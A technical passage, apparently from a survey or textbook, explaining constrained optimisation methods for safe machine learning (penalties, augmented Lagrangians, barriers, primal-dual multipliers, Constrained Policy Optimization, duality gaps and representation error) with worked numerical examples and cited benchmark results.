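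90° remains a local minimum at every finite weight, even those above 1.73. The sine is flat there, so the gradient of the penalty is zero while the cosine still pushes the angle upwards. At γ = 10, gradient descent that starts above about 84° ends at 90°, with a violation of 0.5. *An Inexact First-order Method for Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) uses the term *infeasible stationary point* for a point where no small change reduces the violation further, even though feasible points may exist elsewhere. *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) describes an exact penalty method whose guarantee explicitly allows the run to end at such a point.

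### Augmented Lagrangians and barriers

The *augmented Lagrangian* combines a squared penalty of moderate weight with a multiplier. For one inequality constraint it is

f₀(y) + (1/2c)·[max(0, λ + c·f₁(y))² − λ²],

where c is the penalty coefficient. The classic algorithm minimises this over y, replaces λ with max(0, λ + c·f₁(y)), and repeats. With c = 18 and λ = 0 at the start, the example gives y = 1.1, then 1.01, then 1.001, as λ rises from 0 to 1.8 and 1.98. A squared penalty alone needs γ = 999 to get that close, with a curvature of 2,000 above the limit instead of 20.

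The method can also stabilise solutions that a plain Lagrangian cannot. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) restates the classical result that, under regularity conditions, a large enough c makes the augmented Lagrangian strictly convex around a strict local solution. In the angle problem, c must exceed about 1.54 (with x in radians) for this to hold at 30°. The guarantee is local, and a run that reaches 90° stays there whatever the multiplier, because the slope of the sine is zero at that point.

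The classic algorithm minimises almost completely over y before each update of λ. This takes too much computation for a large network, so developers take one or a few gradient steps instead. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that with a single step per update, the method is closely related to *PI control*, which adjusts the multiplier using both the current violation and its latest change. For equality constraints, the two produce identical models at every step, given matching settings and starting values. For inequalities, they share stable solutions but follow different paths. The equivalence no longer holds when training takes several steps between updates. The coefficient c also needs tuning, because its threshold depends on the unknown solution and too large a value makes the problem ill-conditioned again.

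For non-convex problems, *Complexity of quadratic penalty methods with adaptive accuracy under a PL condition* (2026) collects worst-case bounds on the number of evaluations needed to satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to within ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds grow as ε⁻⁵ for one exact penalty method, ε⁻⁴ for a quadratic penalty with gradient descent and ε⁻³ for an augmented Lagrangian. At ε = 0.01, these are 10¹⁰, 10⁸ and 10⁶, ignoring constants. Another analysis of a quadratic penalty also reaches ε⁻³, so these bounds do not rank the methods.

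A *logarithmic barrier* approaches the limit from the safe side. It adds −μ ln(−f₁(y)) to the objective, a term that grows without bound as y nears the limit. In the example, the objective becomes (y − 2)² − μ ln(1 − y), and at μ = 0.02 its minimum is at y = 0.990. The task loss there is 1.0199, slightly worse than the best feasible value of 1.

For a convex problem with one constraint, this loss of performance is at most μ. The derivative condition at the barrier's minimum y is the same as for the Lagrangian with λ = μ/(−f₁(y)), so y also minimises that Lagrangian. The dual value at this λ is therefore f₀(y) + λf₁(y) = f₀(y) − μ. No dual value exceeds the optimal value p*, so f₀(y) − p* ≤ μ. If the algorithm rejects any step that crosses the limit, a run that stops early performs somewhat worse but still satisfies the constraint.

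That makes barriers attractive for safety, but they need a feasible starting point and an accurate measurement of the constraint. Suppose a chat model has a true harm rate of 0.5 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent and training batches of 100 prompts. About 39 per cent of batches contain at least one harmful answer. In those batches the measured rate is at or above the limit, so the logarithm is infinite or undefined even though the model's true rate is within the limit. Barriers also become ill-conditioned near the limit. In the example, the curvature at y = 0.990 is about 206.

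### The dispute over fixed weights

In much of deep learning, developers use a cruder method than any of these. They add the safety cost itself to the loss, giving f₀ + c·C, with a fixed weight c and no limit b. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They expressly exclude classical penalties from their criticism because those apply only to the excess over a limit.

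Their mathematical objection is that a suitable weight may not exist. In the angle problem, every c below 1 gives 90° and every c above 1 gives 0°, so no weight gives 30°. Strongly damped PI updates to the multiplier gave the correct angle at every tested limit, from 0.1 to 0.8, although plain multiplier updates do not converge in this problem.

A theorem of Everett, which Lu, Monteiro and Yuan extend to approximate solutions, shows that any minimiser of the weighted sum is optimal for the constrained problem whose limit equals the level that minimiser reaches. In the hand-solved example, weight 1 gives y = 1.5, which is the right answer when the limit is 1.5. The developer sets the weight rather than the limit, and so has to adjust the weight until the level is acceptable.

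That search can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment that Gallego-Posada and co-authors published in 2022, in which at least half of a network's parameters must equal zero. Finding a good weight by bisection took seven training runs, while a constrained method needed one. On a classification task with a required average probability of 70 per cent for one class, none of 20 weights came within a percentage point of the target, whereas 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The constrained models reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The 20 weights covered six orders of magnitude, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find one that works, so the experiment is evidence only about how much tuning a fixed weight takes. The constrained method increased computing time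 per run by 5.2 per cent for classification and 1.6 per cent for the sparse network.

Weights also transfer poorly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised reward only up to a multiplier of 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left high violation costs, and a learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate. Comparisons of this kind depend on which fixed weights the experimenters try.

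The last objection in *Position* is about accountability. Raising a limit from 1 to 2 per cent is a visible decision to accept more harm. Lowering a weight from 5 to 3 may have the same effect, but colleagues can mistake it for routine tuning.

There are still good reasons to keep fixed weights. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold, where a sharp limit would be arbitrary. A fixed weight also keeps the objective the same throughout training, whereas an adaptive multiplier adds its own dynamics. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that multipliers oscillate and overshoot, which causes violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce this oscillation. Damping adds more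 settings to tune, and noisy batches still keep the multiplier fluctuating.

Much of the strong case against using a plain weighted sum for a firm requirement does not apply to a fixed linear penalty on the excess, γ·max(0, C − b). In the angle problem, such a penalty has the correct global minimum for every weight above 1.73, so the developer needs a large enough weight, not an exact one. The limit b also appears in the objective, so colleagues can see it and auditors can test the model against it. The developer of a neural network can rarely prove that γ is large enough or that training has avoided an infeasible local minimum, so someone must still measure the harm rate after training and retrain the model if the rate exceeds b.

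## Multipliers and trust regions: what an unfinished optimisation leaves unsafe

With a fixed penalty weight, the developer has to guess the multiplier in advance. *Primal-dual* algorithms learn it during training, where "primal" refers to the model's parameters and "dual" to the multiplier. Each round improves the model at the current multiplier λ, then replaces λ with max(0, λ + ηv), where v is the resulting model's constraint violation and η is a step size. This rule worked well with η = 1 in the hand-solved example because the best y moved smoothly as λ rose, but if the best model jumps as λ changes, λ may never settle.

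### Two models and a multiplier that keeps moving

Suppose training can produce only two models. Model A has loss 0 and exceeds the limit by 1. Model B has loss 1 and stays below the limit by 1. The Lagrangian is λ for A and 1 − λ for B, so minimising it selects A when λ is below 1/2 and B when λ is above 1/2.

With η = 0.2 and λ = 0 at the start, the first three rounds select A, and λ rises to 0.6. The fourth round selects B, which lowers λ to 0.4. The fifth selects A again, and the two models alternate from then on. A smaller step keeps λ closer to 1/2 but does not end the alternation, because neither model is exactly at the limit.

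After 1,000 rounds, training has selected A 501 times and B 499 times. The average loss is 0.499, about half of B's. The average violation is 0.002, but A exceeds the limit by 1 every time it is used. A developer who stops after 1,000 rounds deploys B, but stopping one round later would mean deploying A.

The low average violation follows from the update rule. Each update raises λ by at least ηv, so after T rounds from λ = 0,

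average violation ≤ λ_T/(ηT).

The average is therefore small unless the multiplier has grown large, and the Slater margin prevents that. Suppose each round stops early, at a model whose Lagrangian value is within ε of the lowest. Suppose also that some cautious model has margin s and a loss at most F higher than any other model's. Comparing the round's model with the cautious one gives

loss + λv ≤ cautious loss − λs + ε, and therefore v ≤ (F + ε)/λ − s.

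Once λ exceeds (F + ε)/s, the violation is negative and λ falls. The multiplier can overshoot that level by at most one update, so if no model misses the limit by more than V in either direction,

average violation ≤ [(F + ε)/s + ηV]/(ηT).

In the example, F, s and V are all 1. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.006 if each round finds the exact minimum and 0.0065 if each round stops 0.1 above it. Incomplete training within each round therefore has little effect on the average violation. It mainly affects the loss, and a similar argument shows that the average loss exceeds that of the best feasible mixture of models by at most ε + ηV²/2.

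### Which model a guarantee describes

These bounds concern an average over rounds, whereas a developer usually deploys one model. Theorems about primal-dual training can cover several different things:

- *Averaged parameters.* If the constraint is convex, a single model with the average of all rounds' parameters violates the limit by no more than the average violation. Neural networks have no such property.
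- *A randomly chosen model.* The developer stores every round's model and draws one at random. If each user gets a new draw, average harm over users is close to the limit, although half of them get A. If the developer draws once and deploys the result to everyone, there is about a 50 per cent chance that everyone gets A.
- *The best model.* The developer tests every stored model and deploys the feasible one with the lowest loss. In the example this is B, which is safe but has twice the average loss. A theorem that only proves some round was good leaves the developer to find it, and noisy tests favour models that were lucky. PARL's bound on the average squared gradient is of this kind.
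- *The last model.* Developers normally deploy this one, and a bound on the average does not cover it.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a policy at random because storing all the policies takes a lot of memory, and because the safety guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw, so any single policy may be far over the limit. Elenter and co-authors also measured this kind of oscillation in trained networks, in a fairness experiment.

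For a small CMDP whose dynamics are known, the developer can turn the average into one policy. Each policy corresponds to a table of *occupancies*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The developer can average these tables over all rounds and convert the result back into a policy, whose reward and cost equal the averages. Averaging the action probabilities directly does not work in general, because the policies visit different states. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible states for such a table.

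### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

When a system learns while people are using it, every round's policy matters, not only the one that training finally returns. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to count violation over K episodes. With vₖ as the violation of the policy in episode k,

soft violation = max(0, v₁ + … + v_K),

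hard violation = max(0, v₁) + … + max(0, v_K).

In the soft count, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. If the two-model run starts at λ = 0.4, A and B alternate from the first round. After 1,000 rounds, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 500. Zhou and colleagues note that soft violation can stay at zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The soft count is reasonable for an energy budget, where using less on Tuesday offsets using too much on Monday, but it makes no sense for injuries to patients.

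The hard count is stricter but still does not establish that every episode is safe. Ignoring constants, a bound proportional to √K allows about 100 units of violation over 10,000 episodes, which could be 0.01 in every episode or 1 in each of 100 episodes. Each vₖ also concerns only *expected* cost. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in every episode during learning.

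Their algorithm also shows how much exploration can add to violation. It has to try random actions to learn how its environment works, so the policy it runs differs from the policy it returns. With constant exploration, the bound on hard violation for the returned policies grows as √K. For the policies it runs, the bound grows as K^(7/8) when the amount of exploration is chosen to best balance learning and safety. At 10,000 episodes, these bounds are about 100 and 3,200, again ignoring constants. The larger figure still leaves out some of the steps the algorithm takes to reach the states where it explores. The proof also assumes that the environment has a simple low-rank structure and that a finite list of candidate models contains the true one.

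*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring safety during training by the expected length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps, because expected cost does not distinguish concentrated harm from the same amount spread out. A robot that touches a hazard on 20 non-consecutive steps and one that stands in it for 20 steps in a row both have a cost of 20, but their longest runs are 1 and 20.

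### Guarantees for the final policy

To make the last policy converge, researchers change the problem so that the best policy varies smoothly with λ. The usual change is to reward *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, with a small weight τ. In the two-model example, let the policy use A with probability p. Without the entropy term, the best p jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 1/2. With it, the best choice is

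p = 1/(1 + e^((2λ − 1)/τ)),

which passes smoothly through 1/2. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the seventeenth policy has a violation of 0.006, and each further update roughly halves it. The multiplier has to move slowly for this to work, since any step size above 2τ = 0.2 makes the policy oscillate indefinitely. Reducing τ usually distorts the reward less but requires smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

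Lu and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a similar problem. One action has reward 1 and safety score 0, the other has reward 0 and safety score 1, and the average safety score must be at least 0.7. The best policy takes the unsafe action 30 per cent of the time. An earlier primal-dual method oscillated around this solution. Lu and colleagues' method, which adds an entropy term and a small quadratic term in the multiplier, converged to it.

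Lu and colleagues also bound the violation that remains when the search for λ ends early. If the dual value at the final λ is within Δ of the optimum, the best policy at that λ can violate the limit by an amount of order √(Δ/τ). At τ = 0.01, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 therefore requires Δ to be about 10⁻⁶ or smaller, ignoring constants. The hand-solved example had the same square-root relation.

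Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, gave what they believed was the first finite-time guarantee for the last policy of an algorithm that updates policy and multiplier together. Later work relaxed the assumptions and improved the rates. The table follows the comparison by Lu and colleagues, which includes a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues. It lists the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reduce both the reward loss and the constraint violation to order ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

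| Method | Evaluations | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and co-authors | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | episodes of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues, with entropy term | ε⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | one constraint; coverage of all states |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier update | ε⁻⁵ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | exact policy evaluation |
| The same, from an accurate first policy | ε^(−3.5) | 3,200 | 10⁷ | exact policy evaluation |
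| Lu and colleagues, policy almost optimal before each multiplier update | ε⁻² | 100 | 10⁴ | exact policy evaluation; long inner loop |

The coverage assumption requires that an episode can start in any state, so a delivery robot would have to begin some episodes at the top of the stairs. Another method from Ding and colleagues needs a number of evaluations that grows only with ln(1/ε), but Lu and colleagues point out that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

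A single policy step per update can be enough because the multiplier moves slowly, so the policy from the previous round is almost right for the next one. Taking more steps improves the exponent, which is 2 + 3/2ᴷ with K policy steps and an accurate start. It falls from 3.5 for one step to 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three.

None of these results yet covers neural networks. The October 2026 results assume a positive Slater margin, and the main theorems also assume a small number of states and actions whose values the algorithm computes exactly. An extension to policies built from linear features requires representation error of order ε⁴, which is 10⁻⁴ at ε = 0.1. The experiments used environments with 21 and 25 states, after tuning each method's settings.

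A guarantee for the last policy removes the dependence on when training stops, but the policy still makes random choices. In the two-model example, the final policy uses A half the time. If nobody must ever get A, the developer needs a different constraint.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

For a physical robot, violations during training can already hurt someone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned multiplier is no substitute for a hard safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy near its limit. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats these steps:

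1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.
3. Among policies close to the current one, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit.

The two policies are "close" if the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ on average. The policies that meet this condition form the *trust region*. CPO also calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over, which avoids the delay while λ adjusts.

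The cost estimate in step 3 has a systematic error because it uses the states that the *current* policy visits. Suppose a robot enters a storeroom with probability 0.1 and, once inside, runs with probability 0.1. Running there has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.5, the true cost is 0.25. CPO's estimate adds the effects of the two changes separately and gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. It omits the remaining 0.16, which comes from the robot running more often on the additional visits. Under a limit of 0.1, the policy would pass even though its true cost is two and a half times the limit.

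The trust region rules out such a large change. At δ = 0.01, the two probabilities can rise together to only about 0.145 each, where the estimated cost is 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021.

Achiam and colleagues bound the error for any CMDP. In their formula γ is the discount factor (β in the CMDP definition above), not a penalty weight. Let ε_C be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value, and let D be the average total variation distance between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Their result is that

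true cost ≤ estimated cost + 2γε_C·D/(1 − γ)².

Pinsker's inequality, a standard relation between the two distances, implies that D ≤ √(δ/2). The estimated cost is at most the limit b, and 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ), so

true cost ≤ b + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the bound on the violation is √0.02 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is then about 14 times the largest possible total, so it rules out no possible violation.

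Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 at the same ε_C would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller. In practice δ could be somewhat larger, because ε_C also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But the developer cannot easily measure ε_C, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would satisfy the constraint at every step, given exact calculations and a feasible start. They did not use it because its steps would be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. In practice, CPO replaces the objective and the constraint with linear approximations, then shortens any step whose sampled cost estimate violates the constraint. If no policy in the trust region appears feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained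 Policy Optimization*, add that the bound omits the error in estimating costs and advantages from a limited number of episodes.

### Measured violations

In the 2017 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, CPO appeared to do much better than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples without touching bombs. In the simpler environments, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. A primal-dual baseline was usually safe by the end of training but not throughout. In one task with this baseline, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

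In most of these tests, the researchers plotted a cost they had deliberately inflated by adding a learned prediction of entering an unsafe state soon. This safety margin almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, the policies were close to the limit but less reliably within it.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a common set of environments for measuring whether agents respect safety limits during training. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that the difficulty of simulating the real world, including human behaviour, would push developers to train directly in it. CPO lost its apparent advantage on this benchmark, where Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods did as well or better. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained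 MDPs* (2025) quotes the benchmark's creators as concluding that constrained methods needed to be stronger or better tuned.

CPO showed the same weakness in later tests. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), it exceeded the limit in all four tasks, two of them from Safety Gym, and had the highest reward in two. The paper attributes the violations to approximation errors. The multiplier methods were too cautious in one task and slow to reach the limit in another because their updates were slow and unstable.

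*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) offers evidence that backtracking can explain why earlier methods came close to satisfying their constraints. A method that repeatedly exceeds its limit and then takes a step to reduce cost can have an average cost near the limit, so its soft violation stays small while its hard violation keeps growing.

In a recent comparison, Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times in each of three simulated tasks. They allowed the total cost of an episode to exceed a set level with probability at most 0.02. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a robot that must reach a target without entering hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. PPO is a standard method without a constraint, and Canary is their own method. Each cell gives the probability of exceeding the cost level, averaged over the second half of training,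 followed by the average reward.

| Task | PPO | CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.694; 1,321 | 0.030; 203 | 0.002; 81 |
| PointGoal | 0.512; 69.0 | 0.060; 12.1 | 0.011; 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 0.308; 1.00 | 0.041; 0.96 | 0.016; 0.67 |

CPO removed most of the violations but still exceeded the limit by a factor of 1.5 to 3. None of its runs met the limit in EcoAnt or PointGoal, and only 7 per cent did in IcyLake. In practice, CPO's violations are far smaller than its theory allows. The worst-case bound gives no useful figure to compare with these results, because the experiments did not discount costs and the bound tends to infinity as γ approaches 1.

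CPO has difficulty here partly because it learns only from whether each episode exceeded the level. At a true probability of 0.02, a batch of 100 episodes contains two such episodes on average, and 13 per cent of batches contain none. Canary uses the mean and variance of the cost instead, so every episode with a cost contributes. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost for any distribution with a given mean and variance. For a limit of 0.02, the inequality requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the permitted level. If that level is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean cost can be at most 30, which helps explain Canary's low rewards.

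Canary met the 0.02 limit in every EcoAnt run and in 87 per cent of runs in each of the other two tasks, even though it did not finish its optimisation. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended up violating the seven-standard-deviation condition that the algorithm was trying to enforce. The true probability of exceeding the level stayed low in most of these runs because Cantelli's inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. A less cautious formula could have badly underestimated that probability. For EcoAnt, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have given about one in a billion, roughly two million times lower than the measured rate.

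## Limited model classes: how representation error becomes constraint violation

In the two-model problem above, the best safe choice is model B, with a loss of 1, but no multiplier gives a dual value above 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/2. The gap disappears if the developer can also train a model that behaves like A on half of the inputs and like B on the other half, where each half is typical of the whole. This model has a loss of 1/2 and no violation, so the best safe loss falls to 1/2.

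Large neural networks can approximate many such combinations closely, so a training problem with many local minima can still have almost no duality gap. The remaining gap depends on how much the network cannot express.

### Convex in functions, not in parameters

Suppose a network with two parameters computes f(x) = w₁w₂x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute f(x) = x, but their average, (0, 0), computes f(x) = 0. If the right answer is x, both settings have zero squared loss and their average has positive loss, so the loss is not convex in the parameters. It is convex in the outputs, and averaging the two models' outputs gives x again.

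Training the network therefore amounts to solving a convex problem over functions, restricted to those the network can compute. With convex losses and a Slater margin, the problem over functions has no duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to losses that are not convex even in the outputs, such as error rates. For classification, the extension requires that no single input has positive probability and that the function class allows splicing, which means using one function on some inputs and another on the rest. The condition on inputs matters because a deterministic model cannot split a single input between A and B.

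Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the corresponding result for CMDPs with bounded rewards and a Slater margin. Averaging the occupancies of the best policies under two different sets of limits gives, as before, the occupancy of a single policy, which has the average of their rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and with a Slater margin this gives a zero gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that non-convexity is not what makes these problems hard. But a multiplier method can still alternate between policies, as it did in the two-model problem.

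The proof allows every possible policy, including random ones. For a limited class, Paternain and colleagues suppose that some policy in it matches any given policy to within ε, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities in the worst state. The occupancies then differ by at most ε/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. Suppose a robot should never step into a pit, but its network cannot output a probability below 0.005 for that step. Then ε is 0.01. If the robot cannot climb out and β = 0.99, it spends about 33 per cent of its discounted time in the pit. The occupancies differ by 0.67, compared with a bound of 1 and a largest possible difference of 2. (A limited class also puts a floor under the accuracy of policy-gradient training, which is a separate error.)

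### Representation error and the value gap

Let ν be a distance such that every function in the larger, convex class is within ν of some network's function. The smallest suitable convex class contains all averages of the networks' functions and the limits of those averages. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units has a much smaller ν than one with 10, and enough units can make ν as small as desired, but the exact value of ν is usually hard to determine.

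The meaning of ν depends on how the distance combines errors across inputs. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, by Chamon and Ribeiro, uses the largest error on any input, while *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, by Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, uses the root-mean-square error. With the root-mean-square error, ν = 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, or an error of 1 on one input in 10,000.

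Chamon and Ribeiro state that a class learnable from finite data without constraints is also learnable with them, by minimising the sample loss subject to the constraints evaluated on the sample. Chamon and colleagues later gave a counterexample to this rule. In it, the better model has loss 1/16 and meets two constraints with no slack. Sampling error makes this model violate one constraint or the other in practically every sample, so the rule selects a model with loss 1/8, however large the sample. The rule is also hard to apply to a neural network, since even finding a feasible model can be difficult.

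Both papers therefore turn to the dual problem. For exact expectations, its value is within

Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁)

of the network's best safe loss. M is the largest rate at which any of the losses changes with the outputs, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. For one constraint, the argument has three steps:

1. Tighten the limit by Mν and take the best function under the tighter limit. Some network is within ν of it. That network's constraint value is at most Mν higher, so the network meets the original limit. Its loss is also at most Mν higher.
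2. Tightening the limit by Mν raises the best function's loss by at most λMν, where λ is the multiplier of the tightened problem.
3. The function problem has no duality gap. Its dual value is no higher than the network's, because a minimum over more functions can only be lower.

Together, these steps bound the gap by Mν + λMν.

The first step requires a model that meets the limit with more than Mν to spare, so representation error uses up part of the Slater margin. Chamon and colleagues show that if the margin is Mν + ξ and the losses lie between 0 and B, the multipliers sum to at most B/ξ. With B = 1, Mν = 0.01 and a margin of 0.11, the multipliers sum to at most 10 and the gap is at most 0.11. If the margin is only 0.012, these bounds rise to 500 and about 5, and the bound on the gap is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

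In both papers, ν affects only the bound on the objective, and the bound on violation contains only estimation error. A small network may still be less safe as well as less useful, because the 2021 theorem establishes only that *some* minimiser of the Lagrangian nearly meets the limits. In the two-model problem at λ = 1/2, both A and B are minimisers. B is feasible, but training may return A. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called *primal recovery*. Their guarantee for the final step of training covers only the value, and they bound the violation only for a model drawn at random from the whole run.

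### From the value gap to the violation

Elenter and colleagues bound the violation of *every* minimiser of the Lagrangian at an optimal multiplier. Their Theorem 3.1 gives

violation ≤ M·[1 + κ₁κ₀(1 + Δ)]·√(2m·(Mν/μ)·(1 + ‖λ‖₁)).

The constants, apart from ν, are:

- M, the largest rate at which the objective or any constraint changes with the outputs.
- m, the number of constraints.
- μ, the smallest curvature of the objective as a function of the outputs. It must be positive, a condition called *strong convexity*.
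- κ₀ = K/μ, where K is the largest curvature of the objective or any constraint.
- κ₁ = M/σ, where σ measures how independent the constraints are at the best function. It is zero if one constraint duplicates another.
- ‖λ‖₁, the sum of the network problem's optimal multipliers.
- Δ, the larger of that sum and the corresponding sum for the function problem.

For one constraint, with M, μ, κ₀, κ₁, Δ and ‖λ‖₁ all equal to 1, the value gap is at most 2ν and the violation is at most 3 × √(4ν), or 6√ν:

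| ν | Bound on value gap | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

Dividing ν by 100 thus divides the bound on the value gap by 100, but the bound on violation by only 10. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01, ν would have to be about 0.000003.

The proof compares the network with the best function, which meets every limit, and splits the difference into two parts. For ν = 0.01 and the same constants, the two parts have the following values.

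Restricting the class to networks changes the optimal multiplier. The dual functions of the two problems differ by at most Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁), which is 0.02 at the network problem's optimal multiplier, so the function problem's dual value there is within 0.02 of its maximum. This dual has curvature of at least 1/4, so the two optimal multipliers differ by at most √(2 × 0.02/0.25) = 0.4. Its slope is the constraint value of the minimising function and changes by at most 1 per unit of multiplier, so the constraint value changes by at most 0.4.

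*The model class changes.* With the multiplier fixed at the network's value, the Lagrangian values of the best function and the best network differ by at most 0.02. Because the objective is strongly convex, their constraint values differ by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

The total is 0.6. Both square roots arise because a function is nearly flat close to its optimum, so a small error in value allows a much larger error in position. A developer can therefore know the best safe loss to within 0.02 while the model they have may exceed its safety limit by far more. The guarantee on that model's own loss is 0.64, which is also much weaker than the value gap.

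These are worst-case figures. In the hand-solved problem, suppose the class contains only the numbers 0.01, 0.03, …, 1.99. Every y between 0 and 2 is then within ν = 0.01 of the class. At the optimal multiplier of 2, the minimisers in the class are 0.99 and 1.01, so the violation is at most 0.01. With M = 4, κ₀ = 1, κ₁ = 4, μ = 2 and both multipliers equal to 2, the theorem's formula gives a bound of 18, although no y in this range can violate the limit by more than 1. The violation here is proportional to ν, not to √ν.

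### The COMPAS experiment

Elenter and colleagues tested these ideas by predicting reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They required predictions to stay nearly the same when only a person's recorded gender or race was changed. For each such change, the average KL divergence between the original and new predictions could be at most 0.001. Near a predicted risk of 50 per cent, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 2 percentage points.

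The model was a two-layer network with 64 hidden units. Its accuracy settled about halfway through training, but the constraint values kept oscillating. Each constraint except one was violated on 30 to 45 per cent of later iterations, and at least one constraint was violated on 85 per cent of them. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually have produced a model that violated a constraint.

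The experiment compared three predictors: one trained without constraints, the last model from a constrained training run, and a randomised predictor that drew a model from that run for each prediction. The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate but more sensitive to gender and race. The last model and the randomised predictor had similar accuracy and similar violations, which supports deploying a single model but does not establish that either predictor meets every limit.

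In a further test, the researchers reduced capacity by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions with a fixed random map, not by changing the size of the network. The violation of the last models fell by up to an order of magnitude as capacity increased, which agrees in direction with the theorem. But the projection also removes information about each person, so the test does not isolate the effect of network size. It also does not confirm the square-root rate, because the researchers did not measure ν.

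### Do the assumptions fit deep networks?

*Strong convexity.* Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is convex in a network's raw outputs, but it flattens as the network becomes confident. For two classes its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If μ is 0.001 and M, K, σ and the multipliers stay at 1, κ₀ rises to 1,000 and the violation bound at ν = 0.01 rises from 0.6 to about 12,700. Measuring outputs as probabilities restores the curvature, but the loss then becomes arbitrarily steep near p = 0, so M is infinite unless the developer keeps predictions away from zero.

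The √ν bound on violation also requires the constraints to be convex in the outputs, so it does not cover error rates, although the value bound of Chamon and colleagues does. The approximation requirement is also much harder for a language model to meet, because it must approximate every possible distribution over whole answers rather than a function with a few outputs.

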